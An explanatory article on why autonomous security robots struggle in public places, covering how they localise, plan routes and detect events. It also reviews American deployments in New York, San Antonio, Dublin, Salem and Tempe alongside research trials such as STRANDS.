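# Why autonomous security robots struggle in parks, stations and airports

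## How a security robot works and what it is asked to do

A security robot is a mobile robot that patrols a site, records what it senses and sends alerts to people, who decide what to do. Businesses, police forces and city governments lease them for car parks, offices, hospitals, stations and airports. The K5 appears most often in the American record. It is a white, cone-shaped robot made by Knightscope, a Silicon Valley company founded in 2013. It stands about 1.6 metres tall, weighs 420 pounds (190 kg) and moves at up to 3 miles an hour, a walking pace. Other models work indoors. *Robots are your new office security guard* (Kingson, 2023) describes five-foot robots that move along office hallways looking for anything from a broken fire alarm to suspicious activity.

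At least 13 of the 21 public deployments that the newsroom Proof News traced have ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*, published in August 2026. In the same article, Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, offers a technical reason. She says AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can do "miserably" outside the data that engineers trained them on. Whether that explains the failures depends on which decisions the software makes during a patrol, and it makes fewer than the word "autonomous" suggests.

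### One patrol, from map to alert

Before the robot's first patrol, people decide where and when it will go and which areas it must avoid. According to Knightscope's *How the K5 Robot Patrols Without Human Help*, the client supplies a basic map and points out the areas to cover, and company staff program the routes. The client can later change the routes by hour or day. Rash (2014), in *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun*, described an early K5 that spent half an hour on a training run to build its internal map. Operators then corrected the map and drew in zones the robot had to avoid.

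The K5 monitors its surroundings with four wide-angle cameras, a thermal camera and four microphones. It navigates with six lidar units, which measure distance using laser light, and thirteen sonar units, which measure distance using sound. *Knightscope K5 robot*, a trade-magazine profile by Donaldson based on company interviews, also lists wheel encoders, which count the turns of the wheels, and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation.

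Knightscope wrote the K5's software in-house. *The Marathon 2* (Macenski, Martín and colleagues, 2020) gives a more open account of how such software fits together. It describes Navigation2, a free navigation system that many kinds of mobile robot can run.

A security robot starts with a map. To make it, someone drives the robot around while the software draws a floor plan and works out where the robot is on it, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping. The map is usually a grid of small squares, each marked as free, occupied or unknown. Macenski and colleagues made their map in advance and kept it fixed during the trial.

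On patrol, the software then has to keep track of where the robot is. This is localisation: estimating the robot's own position on a map from its sensor readings. Counting wheel turns is not enough, because small errors add up over distance. Navigation2 therefore uses Monte Carlo localisation, which keeps a large cloud of guesses about the robot's position and heading. Each time the robot moves, the software

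1. shifts every guess by the movement that the wheels and inertial sensors registered,
2. works out what the laser ought to measure from each guessed position if the map is right,
3. compares this with what the laser did measure, and
4. keeps more of the guesses that fit and fewer of those that don't.

A tight cloud means the estimate has little uncertainty, and a scattered one means the robot may be lost. Donaldson reports that the K5 relies mainly on its own map because satellite signals are poor indoors and between tall buildings.

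Next comes the route. The software that finds it, the global planner, gives every square on the map a cost that rises near obstacles. In one of the planners that Macenski, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *From the Desks of ROS Maintainers*, survey, the price of moving to a neighbouring square is

$$\text{price} = d\left(1 + w\,\frac{c}{c_{max}}\right)$$

where *d* is the distance, *c* the cost of the square, *c_max* the highest possible cost and *w* a weight that an engineer sets. In open space *c* is zero and the price is just the distance. With *w* at 2, a square at the maximum cost counts as three times its length. The planner picks the sequence of squares with the lowest total, so a larger *w* buys a wider berth around obstacles at the price of a longer walk.

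The local planner is the software that follows this route, using live sensor readings to choose the robot's next movement so that it advances without hitting anything. In the 2020 trial, it could not tell people from other obstacles. It treated a student in the corridor as an occupied patch of floor and did not predict where she would go next. When the robot got stuck, it ran through a list of recovery behaviours: erasing its record of temporary obstacles, turning on the spot to get a fresh view, or waiting. Two robots used these behaviours 168 times over a combined 37.4 miles in a Spanish university building, without a collision.

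A recovery of this kind differs from an intervention, in which a person must rescue, restart or correct the robot. Macenski and colleagues report no interventions, though it is slightly unclear what counts as one. When students stood exactly on a point the robot was heading for, someone asked them to move. This took less than a minute in total over nearly 23 hours.

While the robot drives, a detector examines the camera images for things on a list. In *SafeGuard ASF* (2026), a research prototype for industrial sites, the detector first finds a person. A fixed rule then raises an alert if three conditions are met: the zone is restricted, the hour is outside the allowed times, and the person is not authorised. The rule does not consider what the person is doing there. To check authorisation, a second network converts the person's appearance into 512 numbers and compares them with stored entries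 for authorised staff. A similarity of 0.7 counts as a match. The software detects the person and compares them with the staff list, but people chose the restricted zones, the allowed hours, the names on the list and the 0.7 threshold.

The alert goes to a human operator. A robot began a public trial at a bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026. When it flags an unattended bag or a smoker, a controller looks at the live picture, sends the nearest guard and can talk to bystanders through the robot's speaker, according to the security contractor's chairman in The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL's bus terminal*. San Antonio's airport planned a smaller role for its K5. Before the trial, KSAT's *San Antonio airport to get 420 pound 'autonomous security robot'* reported that the robot would drive to a door alarm and film the badge of whoever had set it off, and an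 employee in the command centre would decide whether that person belonged there.

A security robot needs someone to watch its feeds. According to Donaldson, police clients send the K5's feeds to dispatchers or officers, while Knightscope's own analysts monitor them for private clients, such as apartment complexes, that cannot keep watch around the clock.

At the end of a patrol, the robot finds its own way to a charging station. Knightscope's article on patrols gives a patrol time of 1 to 1.5 hours per charge, but the company's specification sheet gives 2.5 to 3 hours.

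Donaldson describes all this as equal to "Level 5 autonomy". On the scale that carmakers use, Level 5 means driving anywhere a human could, in any conditions, and the K5 does not do that. Like every such machine, it has operating conditions, which are the stated places, weather, hours, crowd levels and tasks its makers designed and tested it for. Knightscope's specification sheet limits it to wheelchair-accessible surfaces, ramps of up to 20% and a range of outside temperatures, but gives no figure for crowds.

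### How engineers train and test a detector

The detectors in these machines are mostly narrow AI, meaning systems that engineers build and train for only a limited set of tasks. People first mark the right answers on a large set of images, for example by drawing a box around each person or adding the label "smoke". The detector is a network with millions of adjustable numbers. For each image, the training program measures how far the network's answer is from the marked one, then adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times.

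A network of that size can partly memorise its training images, so a good score on them proves little. Engineers therefore hold back some labelled images and test the finished detector only on those. Two common measures are precision, the share of alerts that were right, and recall, the share of real events that the detector caught. *SafeGuard ASF* reports a precision of 0.971 and a recall of 0.948 for intruders, so in that test about 3 in 100 intruder alerts were wrong and the detector missed about 5 in 100 intruders. The figures hold for images like those in the test, but test images from the same cameras and site as the training images cannot show how well the detector would work elsewhere.

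Labelled examples of security incidents are hard to come by. For *Designing Multi-Robot Ground Video Sensemaking with Public Safety Professionals*, Zhou, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten public video collections and 13,234 crime records from three American campuses, and asked five police professionals which events mattered. After excluding events that a camera could not pick up or that would be impractical to stage, they arrived at 38 kinds that a patrolling robot could see. They then had 22 actors perform them in front of a ground robot for 20 videos, half by day and half by night. The labels are reliable because the researchers knew what each actor was supposed to be doing, but the videos don't show real incidents. Zhou and colleagues also note that most earlier collections come from fixed cameras, and that models trained on fixed video do poorly on the shakier footage from a moving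 camera.

Some recent prototypes skip most of the task-specific training by using a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) tested a patrol robot with a foundation model that takes in images and produces text explanations. The model's answers matched the labels in 114 of 125 trials. The robot took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds to go from image to alert, compared with about 0.15 seconds for intruder detection in *SafeGuard ASF*.

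### Structured in one respect, open in another

Engineers call an environment structured when its layout, lighting, traffic and permitted behaviour are controlled or change little. In an unstructured environment, these change in ways that the designers could not list in advance. Real sites fall somewhere between the two, and a site can be more structured in some respects than in others. The table gives rough placements for four typical sites.

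| | Locked warehouse at night | Airport staff corridor | Station concourse | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Racks stay put, pallets move | Fixed | Walls stay put; queues, luggage and stalls move | Paths stay put; plants, furniture and events change |
| Ground | Flat | Flat | Flat, with stairs and escalators | Grass, mud, roots, slopes, water |
| Light and weather | Controlled | Controlled | Partly controlled; daylight and wet floors near doors | Uncontrolled |
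| Traffic | None | Light, staff only | Dense, in waves | From empty to crowded, with children, dogs and bicycles |
| Permitted behaviour | Nobody should be there | Badge holders may pass | Wide, with some posted bans | Very wide |

A concourse has a floor almost as smooth as a warehouse's, but people use it in almost as many ways as they use a park. A robot built for smooth surfaces can drive there all day and still have little to help it tell a waiting passenger from a loiterer. When a park closes its gates at midnight, its traffic and permitted behaviour become similar to a warehouse's, but the ground is still muddy.

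A structured space can still be hard for a robot to navigate. In *5 Challenges When Creating Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Santora, 2018), Paul Behnke of the robot software company Brain Corporation says that an open, empty gymnasium is as hard to navigate as a cluttered space full of people, because it has no features to tie a map to. A space with clear rules can also have frequent alarms. The rule for the staff corridors at San Antonio's airport is about as simple as possible, but the airport's director told KSAT that people set off door alarms there every day, many of them by accident.

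### The guard's job and the robot's share of it

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics says security guards guard, patrol or monitor premises to prevent theft, violence or infractions of rules. An older edition of its career guide, *What Security Guards and Gaming Surveillance Officers Do*, lists more specific duties: monitoring alarms and cameras, controlling who comes in, making security checks, writing reports and interviewing witnesses. These duties require rather different abilities, since a guard has to be seen, observe, judge what he observes, intervene and calm people down. He often does so without help at hand, as only 13.9% of American guards in 2025 had a supervisor in their immediate work area. Only 9.6% had to work around crowds, so working in a busy concourse is unusual for human guards too.

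Robots attempt the first two, being seen and observing, in full. Knightscope's pitch centers on being seen. The company's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Donaldson that a K5 with its strobe lights flashing works like a marked police car parked in a high-risk area. The robot observes through its cameras and can do so all night without getting bored.

Security robots attempt judgment only in the limited sense of applying a rule like the one in *SafeGuard ASF*. William Plante, who works for a company that installs security systems, writes in ASIS International's undated article *Revolutionizing Security* that current robots are limited to basic tasks such as patrolling set routes and reporting anomalies. He expects language models to change this. His enthusiasm for the technology makes his modest account of what it can do now easier to believe.

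Current security robots hardly intervene beyond talking. A K5 can sound an alarm and play messages, and Li calls arming it a "bright red line" that he will not cross. A patrol robot in Beijing's Yuyuantan Park recognises smoking and plays a recorded reminder, according to Global Times' *72 robot 'employees' deployed across 14 Beijing parks* (2026), a Chinese state-media report. The *SafeGuard ASF* prototype approaches an unknown person, issues a verbal challenge and coordinates with other robots to form a perimeter, but human security staff still decide whether to intervene. *Optimized Human-Robot Co-Dispatch Planning for Petro-Site Surveillance under Varying Criticalities* (2026) treats human oversight of such escalation decisions as an ethical and regulatory requirement. One exception, mentioned in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025),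 is a 275-pound spherical robot that Chinese police introduced to track and pursue suspects at up to 22 miles an hour.

Security robots do not calm people down themselves, though a human controller can talk to people through the robot's speaker. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company near Columbus, Ohio, told Proof News that de-escalating a tense situation takes a human touch and that "a robot can't do that."

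## What happened when security robots were deployed

Proof News counted 21 American deployments of security robots since 2015, at least 13 of which have ended. Its reporters contacted contract holders and searched news articles. 404 Media published the result in August 2026, and Iowa Public Radio covered it the same month in *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026). Knightscope had the most contracts on the list and most of the cancellations.

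Thirteen out of 21 is 62%, but this is not a failure rate, because the Proof News list is far from complete and probably overrepresents public programmes and deployments that ended badly. Proof News found 21 deployments across the whole industry in a decade, while Knightscope alone had 25 customers in June 2019 and 23 a year later, according to company figures quoted by IPVM, a trade publication on video surveillance. Public programmes are easier to find because city councils vote on robots in public and local reporters notice when the machines leave, whereas a bank can renew or drop one without telling anybody.

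A failure rate also has to be measured over a fixed period, for example as the share of contracts that clients did not renew after a year, because a robot deployed in 2016 could have been withdrawn at any point in ten years, compared with about one year for a robot deployed in 2025. The reporters also do not know what happened to every robot. They got no answer from the Silicon Valley shopping centre where a Knightscope robot rolled over a small child's foot in 2016, or from the Washington property where another fell into a fountain in 2017.

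Some clients also end programmes for reasons that have little to do with how well the robot works. *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reported that an animal shelter, the San Francisco SPCA, gave up its Knightscope robot in December 2017. During the robot's first month, people had smeared it with barbecue sauce and faeces, thrown a tarpaulin over it and nearly knocked it over. According to SDM (2017), a security trade magazine, it kept patrolling and sending pictures, and crime in the area seemed to fall, though a month is too short to show that the robot caused this. The shelter withdrew it because of allegations that it targeted homeless people.

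### Five meanings of "failed"

People use the word for at least five different complaints:

- The robot cannot move reliably. It gets lost or stuck, or cannot reach parts of the site.
- It misses events that it should have noticed.
- It raises useless alerts, which cost people time and teach them to ignore the next one.
- It cannot respond. Something happens, and neither the robot nor the people behind it can do anything useful in time.
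- It is not worth its price. The robot may work as designed, but the client can get the same benefit for less, or gets too little benefit to justify the bill.

A client can judge the price against its own budget, but showing that a robot misses events or raises useless alerts requires comparing its alerts with a separate record of what happened on the site. None of the reports on the five programmes below mentions such a comparison, so these two complaints remain mostly guesswork.

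### New York: two months under escort

Mayor Eric Adams put a K5 robot in the Times Square subway station in early October 2023 to deter crime and send live pictures to the police. It was scheduled to patrol from midnight to 6 a.m. Two police officers accompanied it at all times, according to Sommerfeldt's *NYPD ‘robocop’ no longer patrolling following end of pilot program*. Adams suggested that they were there to stop vandals and promised that they would leave once the pilot was over. The patrols ended in early December. The robot then sat in a storage room in the station for two months while the city's six-month contract continued.

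New York planned a two-month pilot, and Adams announced before the robot started that officers would escort it. Some later accounts differ. Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot—for now* describes a trial of nearly six months, which matches the length of the contract but not of the patrols. The San Antonio Report, a local news site in Texas, wrongly said that New York cut the pilot short after it had to assign officers as chaperones.

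It is unclear how much the robot patrolled even in those two months. Kelvin Caines, a security officer at the station, told The New York Times that he rarely saw it away from its charger and that the police never let it do anything. If he is right, New York hardly tested the robot.

Adams praised the price of $9 an hour as "below minimum wage". That rate assumes the robot patrols six hours a night, every night, for seven months, which comes to roughly the $12,250 that city officials had earlier estimated for a seven-month contract. If the city paid the same amount for only two months of nightly patrols, the rate would be about $33 an hour, not including the two officers' pay. The mayor's office would not say what the city had paid. Shane Ferro, a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society, said the police never explained what the robot could do that the cameras already in Times Square could not.

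The police gave no reason for stopping beyond saying that the robot had "completed its pilot deployment". Knightscope's Stacy Stephens would not discuss the client but disputed that the police had retired the robot for good. Proof News later asked city leaders why they had not renewed the deployment, but they did not answer. Cost is the best-supported explanation, because a robot that needs two officers to guard it saves no labour. The K5 also can't climb stairs, which is a real handicap in a subway station, but the city could have known that before it signed. It is not known whether the robot got lost, missed crimes or sent useless alerts.

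In 2021, New York police returned a four-legged robot to its maker, Boston Dynamics, after a public outcry. Two years later, they brought in several more.

### San Antonio: a failure behind closed doors

San Antonio's director of airports, Jesus Saenz, told the city council that his plan differed from New York's because the robot would stay in secured areas and not interact with the public. The council approved the plan seven to three on 22 February 2024. One opponent, Jalen McKee-Rodriguez, argued that other cities had bought Knightscope robots to be innovative and then found them ineffective. The robot would cost $21,000 for the first year and, KSAT reported, $109,000 if the airport kept it for all five years. The airport could end the contract after 30 days. Knightscope would send someone to service the robot every two weeks, and an airport employee would supervise it at first.

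Knightscope announced in September 2024 that the robot had arrived. The company's statement, in SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope deploys security robots at casino and international airport* (2024), gives the robot's location as a "secure, non-public area indoors".

The test lasted a month. Airport spokesperson Ana Flores told Proof News that the robot had difficulty navigating, communicating and reading badges, and that it did not respond efficiently when a door alarm went off. The Star-Telegram's *Airport's robot failure, sheriff's car crash topped this week's news* adds that it had trouble playing messages and sending reliable video and audio. Knutsson, a technology columnist for Fox News, mentions a camera that would not focus properly, and Landymore, in *Ohio Police Fire Robocop for Helping Make Zero Arrests*, says the robot could not move in a straight line. Flores's statement is the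 most reliable of these, because the Star-Telegram item is a news roundup written partly by AI and the other two retell the story in passing. Proof News dates the test to 2024, which fits Knightscope's own announcement. Landymore dates its end to May 2026, probably because news of the failure came out only then.

The airport shipped the robot back and refused to pay the $21,000, saying the project had never got past a free testing period. The failure was technical rather than financial, since the robot could not move reliably or respond. The test offers little evidence of whether the robot could spot trouble, because the door alarm was used for that and a person was to judge the badge that the robot filmed.

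The robot failed in a staff area, where it had no crowds, children or weather to deal with, and its task had a simple rule. The unpredictability of public places cannot explain this failure, so it cannot be the only reason security robots fail.

Knightscope declined to comment, but its chief executive suggested, according to the Star-Telegram, that the robots were used outside their recommended scope. This has some support, since The Dallas Express had quoted Knightscope's website before the trial as saying that the K5 "is best suited for securing large, outdoor spaces", and an airport corridor is not one. But Knightscope sold the service for this job, and its September announcement praised the airport for "strategically defining" the patrol area. If indoor door alarms were out of scope, the company had seven months between the council vote and the announcement to object.

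If the defence is right all the same, a place that looks orderly to a person may not suit a robot. A machine built for a large car park may do worse in a quiet corridor, where it has less room to turn and people expect it at a particular door within a minute or two.

### Dublin: a parking garage, not a park

The police robot in Dublin, Ohio, patrolled the Rock Cress Parking Garage from 25 July 2025 to 12 May 2026, according to Vugrincic's (2026) report from the city, *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*. 404 Media's article incorrectly places it in a downtown park, probably because of the original plan. WHIO, an Ohio broadcaster, had reported that the police would station one robot at Riverside Crossing Park and another in a garage near a library, but the park robot never went into service.

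Dublin therefore provides no evidence of how a security robot performs in a park. It is unclear why the second robot was not used there. Knutsson cites development needs and infrastructure limits at the park, while *Despiden a robot de tránsito que patrulló 10 meses*, an article in the Mexican newspaper Excélsior, cites manufacturing problems but gives no source.

The city had planned to spend $238,440 on two robots over two years. It paid $128,080 for the first year and expects $60,532 back, a refund for the robot that it could not deploy, according to WHIO's *Ohio city discontinues police robot program after failing to meet operational needs*. That leaves a cost of $67,548 for less than ten months in one garage. (Landymore treats the $128,080 as the price of a single robot, but it covered both.)

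Dublin's first-year price was high for Knightscope, at more than $5,300 a month for each robot. The New York and San Antonio contracts both come to $1,750 a month. None of the reports explains the gap. Dublin may have bought extra services with the robot, but at three times the price it had reason to expect more.

Dublin's pilot produced little evidence of benefit. The robot identified no criminal incidents, and its patrols led to no tickets or arrests. The city's spokeswoman, Robyn Gray, said it "did not fully meet our operational needs". Knutsson reports that the city collected no other performance measures because it intended the pilot as a test before any expansion. That reason is odd, because measurements are most useful during a test. The city could have recorded how often people pressed the robot's emergency button, or compared crime in the garage before and after the robot arrived.

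On the evidence, the robot was not worth its price to Dublin. Excélsior, citing official records, reports that it raised no alerts and that nobody used the button. The robot may have missed events, or there may have been none to detect. Excélsior's account would rule out a flood of useless alerts, but it is hard to reconcile with Knutsson's report that the city kept no other measures. Excélsior also writes that technically the robot worked properly, but gives no source. The city has since fitted the garage with mirrors and with gate arms at the entrance and exit. These can't call the police, but they work at any hour without recharging, slowing down every car and showing drivers what is round the corner.

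Montgomery County, Maryland, paid $90,000 to pilot a K5 named Parker in parking garages, according to WTOP's *Montgomery Co. plans meet and greets with garage security robot ‘Parker’* (2025). Council member Natali Fani-González saw about three cars queuing behind the robot because it moved so slowly, and it could not cover certain areas of the garages. It was moving at the speed Knightscope designed it for, but it shared a lane with cars.

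### Salem and Tempe: no money and no explanation

On 2 February 2026, Salem, Oregon, began using three security robots at the Pringle Parkade, a downtown parking garage. The robots, made by the Oregon company Daxbot, are about three feet tall and have digital eyes that can turn into hearts or sunglasses. Two of them took turns patrolling from 4 p.m. to 7 a.m., and the third was a spare. Speed bumps and other changes to the building had only partly reduced reckless driving, trespassing and partying, and the city wanted the robots to reduce them further.

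The robots made few decisions. When one detected a person, an employee in Daxbot's control room in Philomath, Oregon, began watching the live video and decided whether the person was behaving acceptably. Someone walking to a car, for example, could carry on. The employee could call the city's security guards about vandalism or a party, and could call 911 about a crime in progress or an injury. The City of Salem's *Security Robot to Launch at Pringle Parkade* (2026) presents the robot as a supplement to the guards, so that they could cover several garages at once.

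Salem paid $12 an hour for security robots in a parking garage, about a third of what it pays for a guard. Two months of patrols cost about $11,000, according to Salem Reporter's *City tests security robots in Salem parking garage*. The city estimated that installing fixed recording cameras would cost $187,000, nearly as much as three years of robot patrols, and that it would have to pay extra for someone to monitor the cameras.

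Early in the trial, Daxbot had not called the guards or the police. Its salesperson, Mason Reeves, said that the main aim was deterrence and that the robot was meant to reduce calls. This makes the programme hard to judge, because a robot would make no calls whether it scared off every vandal or did nothing.

The trial ran for about three months, a month longer than planned, and ended in April. The city's spokesperson, Nicole Miller, said there was no additional funding for robot security. Police sergeant Trevor Morrison told Proof News that complaints about the garage had fallen "drastically" since the pilot ended, but he did not know whether to credit traffic-calming devices or a lingering effect of the patrols. The trial provides no good evidence for any of the five complaints. The city's failure to find another $5,400 a month doesn't necessarily mean it doubted the robots' value, because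 the facilities budget that paid for the trial has other expenses to cover.

Even less is known about the deployment in Tempe, Arizona, where Daxbots patrolled a mixed-use campus called IDEA Tempe. In a video that went viral and ended up on "America's Funniest Home Videos", one robot told an onlooker to leave the premises and the onlooker outwitted it. Adam Pioth, who posted the video, visited the robots often. He noticed that they later no longer shouted at him, but would stop, look at him and roll on slowly. The robots were gone by March 2026, and neither the campus nor Daxbot answered questions about the end of the deployment. The video shows a robot that could not respond to a man who ignored its order, but this was one encounter and may have had nothing to do with why the robots left.

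### Clients that kept their robots

Other clients have renewed their contracts. Knightscope (2023) announced that seven had signed for another year: a hospital, a hotel, a bank, a property developer, a media company and two residential communities. The company said its products had helped these clients reduce crime, but it gave no figures and did not say how many other clients had left. BriefGlance's *Knightscope Secures $2M in Contracts, Expanding Autonomous Security Footprint* summarises a later announcement of renewals for 21 robots and orders for 20 new ones. A large American health system had renewed for a ninth consecutive year and an entertainment company for an eighth. The Louisiana casino that received a K5 in September 2024 was the tenth property to receive one under a single agreement with a casino operator.

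All of this information comes from the seller, but a public company would take a considerable risk by inventing renewals, and a customer is unlikely to keep paying for a useless machine for nine years. The renewals show that some customers are satisfied with security robots.

Most of the clients that Knightscope describes are private businesses and institutions, whereas New York, Dublin and Salem spent public money. Private sites may suit robots better partly because their owners control who comes in and what they may do there, although hospitals and hotels are busy places. A private client can also be content with less. If a hotel's guests feel safer with a robot in the car park, the hotel has got what it paid for, even if the robot never leads to an arrest. A city has to justify the expense to a council and to reporters, who will want to see arrests.

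The makers are changing what they sell. In 2026 Knightscope bought a guard company, Event Risk, and it now plans to sell robots and human guards together. Knightscope has made a net loss ever since its founding, so the low prices in New York and San Antonio may not reflect what such a service costs to run. Li declined to answer Proof News's questions about the ended programmes, but wrote that technology cannot do everything "and neither can people". Daxbot has moved into checking whether pavements comply with disability law, and at least nine American cities have hired it for this since September 2025.

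Proof News counted only American programmes, so its list excludes the patrol robots in Beijing's parks and at the Kuala Lumpur bus terminal. The reports on those robots date from around their launch, too early to tell whether the clients will keep the robots.

Robots with other jobs have also entered places like those where security robots have had trouble. Dublin calls its own robot lawnmowers a success and has extended them to its larger parks, according to City of Dublin's *Dublin Introduces Two New Autonomous Mowers*. AviationPros' *Meet the New Robot Dog Patrolling LaGuardia Airport* describes a wheeled robot dog that measures air quality in a public terminal at the New York airport and freezes if anyone comes too close. Pittsburgh's airport began a six-month trial of similar machines in autumn 2026, with an employee of the maker watching over them, according to Travel Noire's *Pittsburgh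 Airport Is Testing AI-Powered Robot Dogs To Help Terminal Staff*. They measure air quality first and are later to look for spills and full bins. The airport trials are early and have no published results, but they suggest that a robot can at least get around a busy terminal if it may stop whenever someone is in the way. Such delays matter less when the robot is looking for something like a full bin, which will still be there when it arrives.

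## Finding its way: maps, position and ground

A robot that has to check a door or a full bin must first know where it is on its map. Navigation2 includes Monte Carlo localisation, a method from 1999 that keeps many guesses about the robot's position. *Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots* (Dellaert, Fox and colleagues, 1999) showed that the method could find a robot without being given its starting position. It was also faster and needed less memory than earlier methods, which stored a probability for every square of the map.

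Whether the software keeps a guess depends on the guess's weight:

$$w_i \propto p(z \mid x_i, m)$$

Here *x_i* is a guess at the robot's position and heading, *z* is the latest laser scan and *m* is the map. Each guess's weight is proportional to the probability of getting that scan if the guess and the map were right. The software then draws a new set of guesses from the old ones in proportion to their weights.

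A robot needs an accurate map to work out its position. If its sensor readings fit the map poorly, the estimated position or the map may be wrong, and the formula provides no way to tell which.

### Two corridors that look alike

Suppose a building has two parallel corridors, A and B, that are identical except for an alcove halfway along A. Someone switches the robot on in corridor A without entering its position. The laser reaches both ends, so the software can soon calculate how far along the corridor the robot is, but not which corridor it is in. About 500 of its 1,000 position guesses end up in each.

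The robot drives a metre. The software moves every guess forward by a metre, give or take a few centimetres for wheel slip, and takes a new scan. The scan shows two plain walls and fits both corridors equally well, so about 500 guesses remain in each corridor. A Kalman filter can't represent this split because it keeps a single best estimate with a margin of error, and the average of the two corridors is inside the wall between them. Dellaert and colleagues count the ability to represent such splits as a main advantage of their own method.

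The scan changes at the alcove. If the new scan is nine times as probable in A as in B, the redraw leaves about 900 guesses in A and 100 in B. A second scan with the same ratio leaves about 988 and 12.

Now suppose someone has pushed a cabinet into the alcove since the mapping run, so that its front is flush with the wall. The robot is in corridor A as before, but the laser detects a plain wall where the map of A has an alcove, and this reading fits corridor B nine times better than A.

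| The robot is in corridor A | Alcove empty | Cabinet in the alcove |
|---|---|---|
| Before the alcove | 500 guesses in A, 500 in B | 500 in A, 500 in B |
| After one scan | 900 in A, 100 in B | 100 in A, 900 in B |
| After two scans | 988 in A, 12 in B | 12 in A, 988 in B |

With the cabinet there, the guesses form just as tight a cloud, but in the wrong corridor. A tight cloud shows only that the guesses are close to one another. The robot would now turn at B's doors and avoid B's no-go zones instead of A's.

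If the robot later passes something that only A has, the 12 surviving guesses can multiply until they outnumber the others again. But the redraw involves chance, and a group of 12 can easily vanish first. In *Robust Monte Carlo Localization for Mobile Robots*, Thrun, Fox and colleagues report that the ordinary method performs poorly in certain situations. Their remedy, Mixture-MCL, draws some new guesses from the latest scan instead of from the old guesses, so a corridor with no guesses left can get some back.

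### What spoils the match

One moved chair has little effect on a robot's estimate of its position. Suppose a scan contains 180 distance readings, 150 from walls and 30 from furniture moved since the map was made. At the robot's true position, 150 readings still match the map. Far fewer match half a metre away, so the true position is easy to identify. If only 30 readings came from walls, the true position might match little better than many wrong ones.

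Temporary barriers cause more trouble than chairs because they resemble walls. If workers put up a straight hoarding two metres in front of a wall, the scan fits the map quite well at a position two metres closer to the wall than the robot's true position. Clear glass lets most of the laser light through, so the scan shows whatever is behind it, except where the beam hits nearly head-on and bounces back. A glass wall can therefore appear in the scan and disappear again as the robot drives past.

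In a long hall with smooth walls, the scan is much the same at every point, so the software has to rely on counting wheel turns, and its guesses about the robot's position spread out along the hall. Behnke's empty gymnasium poses the same problem in a wider space.

Satellite positioning can't always make up for what a robot's laser misses. Tall buildings block some signals and reflect others, and a reflected signal travels further, which can shift the calculated position by several metres. Satellite signals are good over an open lawn, where a laser finds little to measure, but poor on a station concourse. A laser can measure the concourse walls instead, unless a crowd hides them.

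Plants change over months. In *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (2025), Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues tested a four-legged robot on a woodland plot near Oxford in October 2023, when it had little undergrowth. By the following June, the undergrowth was about a metre high and dense bushes blocked access, so they had to test elsewhere in the wood. Gardeners limit growth in a city park, but a laser map of its hedges and flower beds made in February will still be wrong in July.

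Even doors can be enough to make a robot lose its position. In *Sobi* (Stuede, Westermann and colleagues, 2021), a guide robot patrolled one floor of a university building in Hannover for 12 working days, covering 66.6 km. The robot finds its position by matching camera images and laser scans to places it has already mapped. When the software found no match, the robot turned slowly on the spot to get a fresh view. It did this 76 times, about once every 880 metres, and 84% of the turns solved the problem. The software restarted the localisation program 12 times, which worked two thirds of the time. Four times, the robot sent a message asking a supervisor to mark its position on the map.

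It also sent five requests for someone to steer it by remote control. Stuede and colleagues write that requests for help were more frequent after big changes, such as when many doors that had been shut during the mapping run stood open, or when closed fire doors blocked the way. Helping usually took less than a minute. The researchers had also hung a poster of pictures and text above the charging station to give the robot something distinctive to match as it set off.

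In Thomas's (2020) *This integrator tried security robots. “No, thank you,” he says*, Patrick Lim of Ademco Security says that a robot in a mall would struggle once the layout changed. Ademco, a Singapore company, tried out several robots in 2015 and 2016, but Lim's comment seems to be a prediction rather than a result of those trials, because according to the article Ademco had no issue with navigation technology as such.

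### A month in an office

Research robots have nevertheless found their way around offices for weeks. A security robot from the European research project STRANDS patrolled a British office in 2014 and 2015, in a scenario developed with the security company G4S. It checked whether fire exits were open and learned how people normally moved so it could react to unusual movements.

For the robot described in *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016), the researchers made a laser map during installation and kept it fixed. The robot located itself on the map with Monte Carlo localisation. Whenever it docked to charge, the software reset its position to that of the dock, so errors could build up only between charges. The researchers also placed a network of points on the map by hand, for example on either side of a door, and the robot planned its routes along the links between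 them.

In 2014, the security robot's longest run lasted 6 days and 19 hours, and it spent 18% of its permitted time on tasks. Most failures that year were software crashes. The researchers made the programs restart automatically, and in 2015 the longest run reached 28 days, with 51% of permitted time spent on tasks. The robot drove 44 km that year and completed 4,631 tasks. The 28-day run ended when the motors stopped responding to commands, which a firmware update later fixed.

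The remaining 49% of permitted time, which typically meant office hours, included charging as well as failures, so the 51% is not a success rate. The 28-day run could also include help from people, because Hawes and colleagues reset the clock only for a failure the robot could not recover from, or for expert help it had not requested. When the robot's bumper touched something, a safety switch cut the motors and the robot had to ask whoever was nearby to push it clear, which did not reset the clock.

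The robot had a list of things to try when it got stuck, such as waiting, reversing the way it had come, and asking for help on its screen and out loud. The table gives the combined 2015 results for the security robot and a similar one in a Viennese care home.

| Problem | Successful recoveries | Unsuccessful recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed | 177 | 148 |
| Navigation failure (no valid path) | 707 | 993 |
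| Stuck on carpet | 16 | 247 |

A recovery counted as successful if no further failure followed within a minute or a metre. A robot wedged beside a desk could make many unsuccessful attempts before one worked, so the 993 unsuccessful attempts do not mean that the robots stayed stuck 993 times. The 900 successful recoveries over 67.7 km, or about one every 75 metres, give a better idea of how often the robots had trouble.

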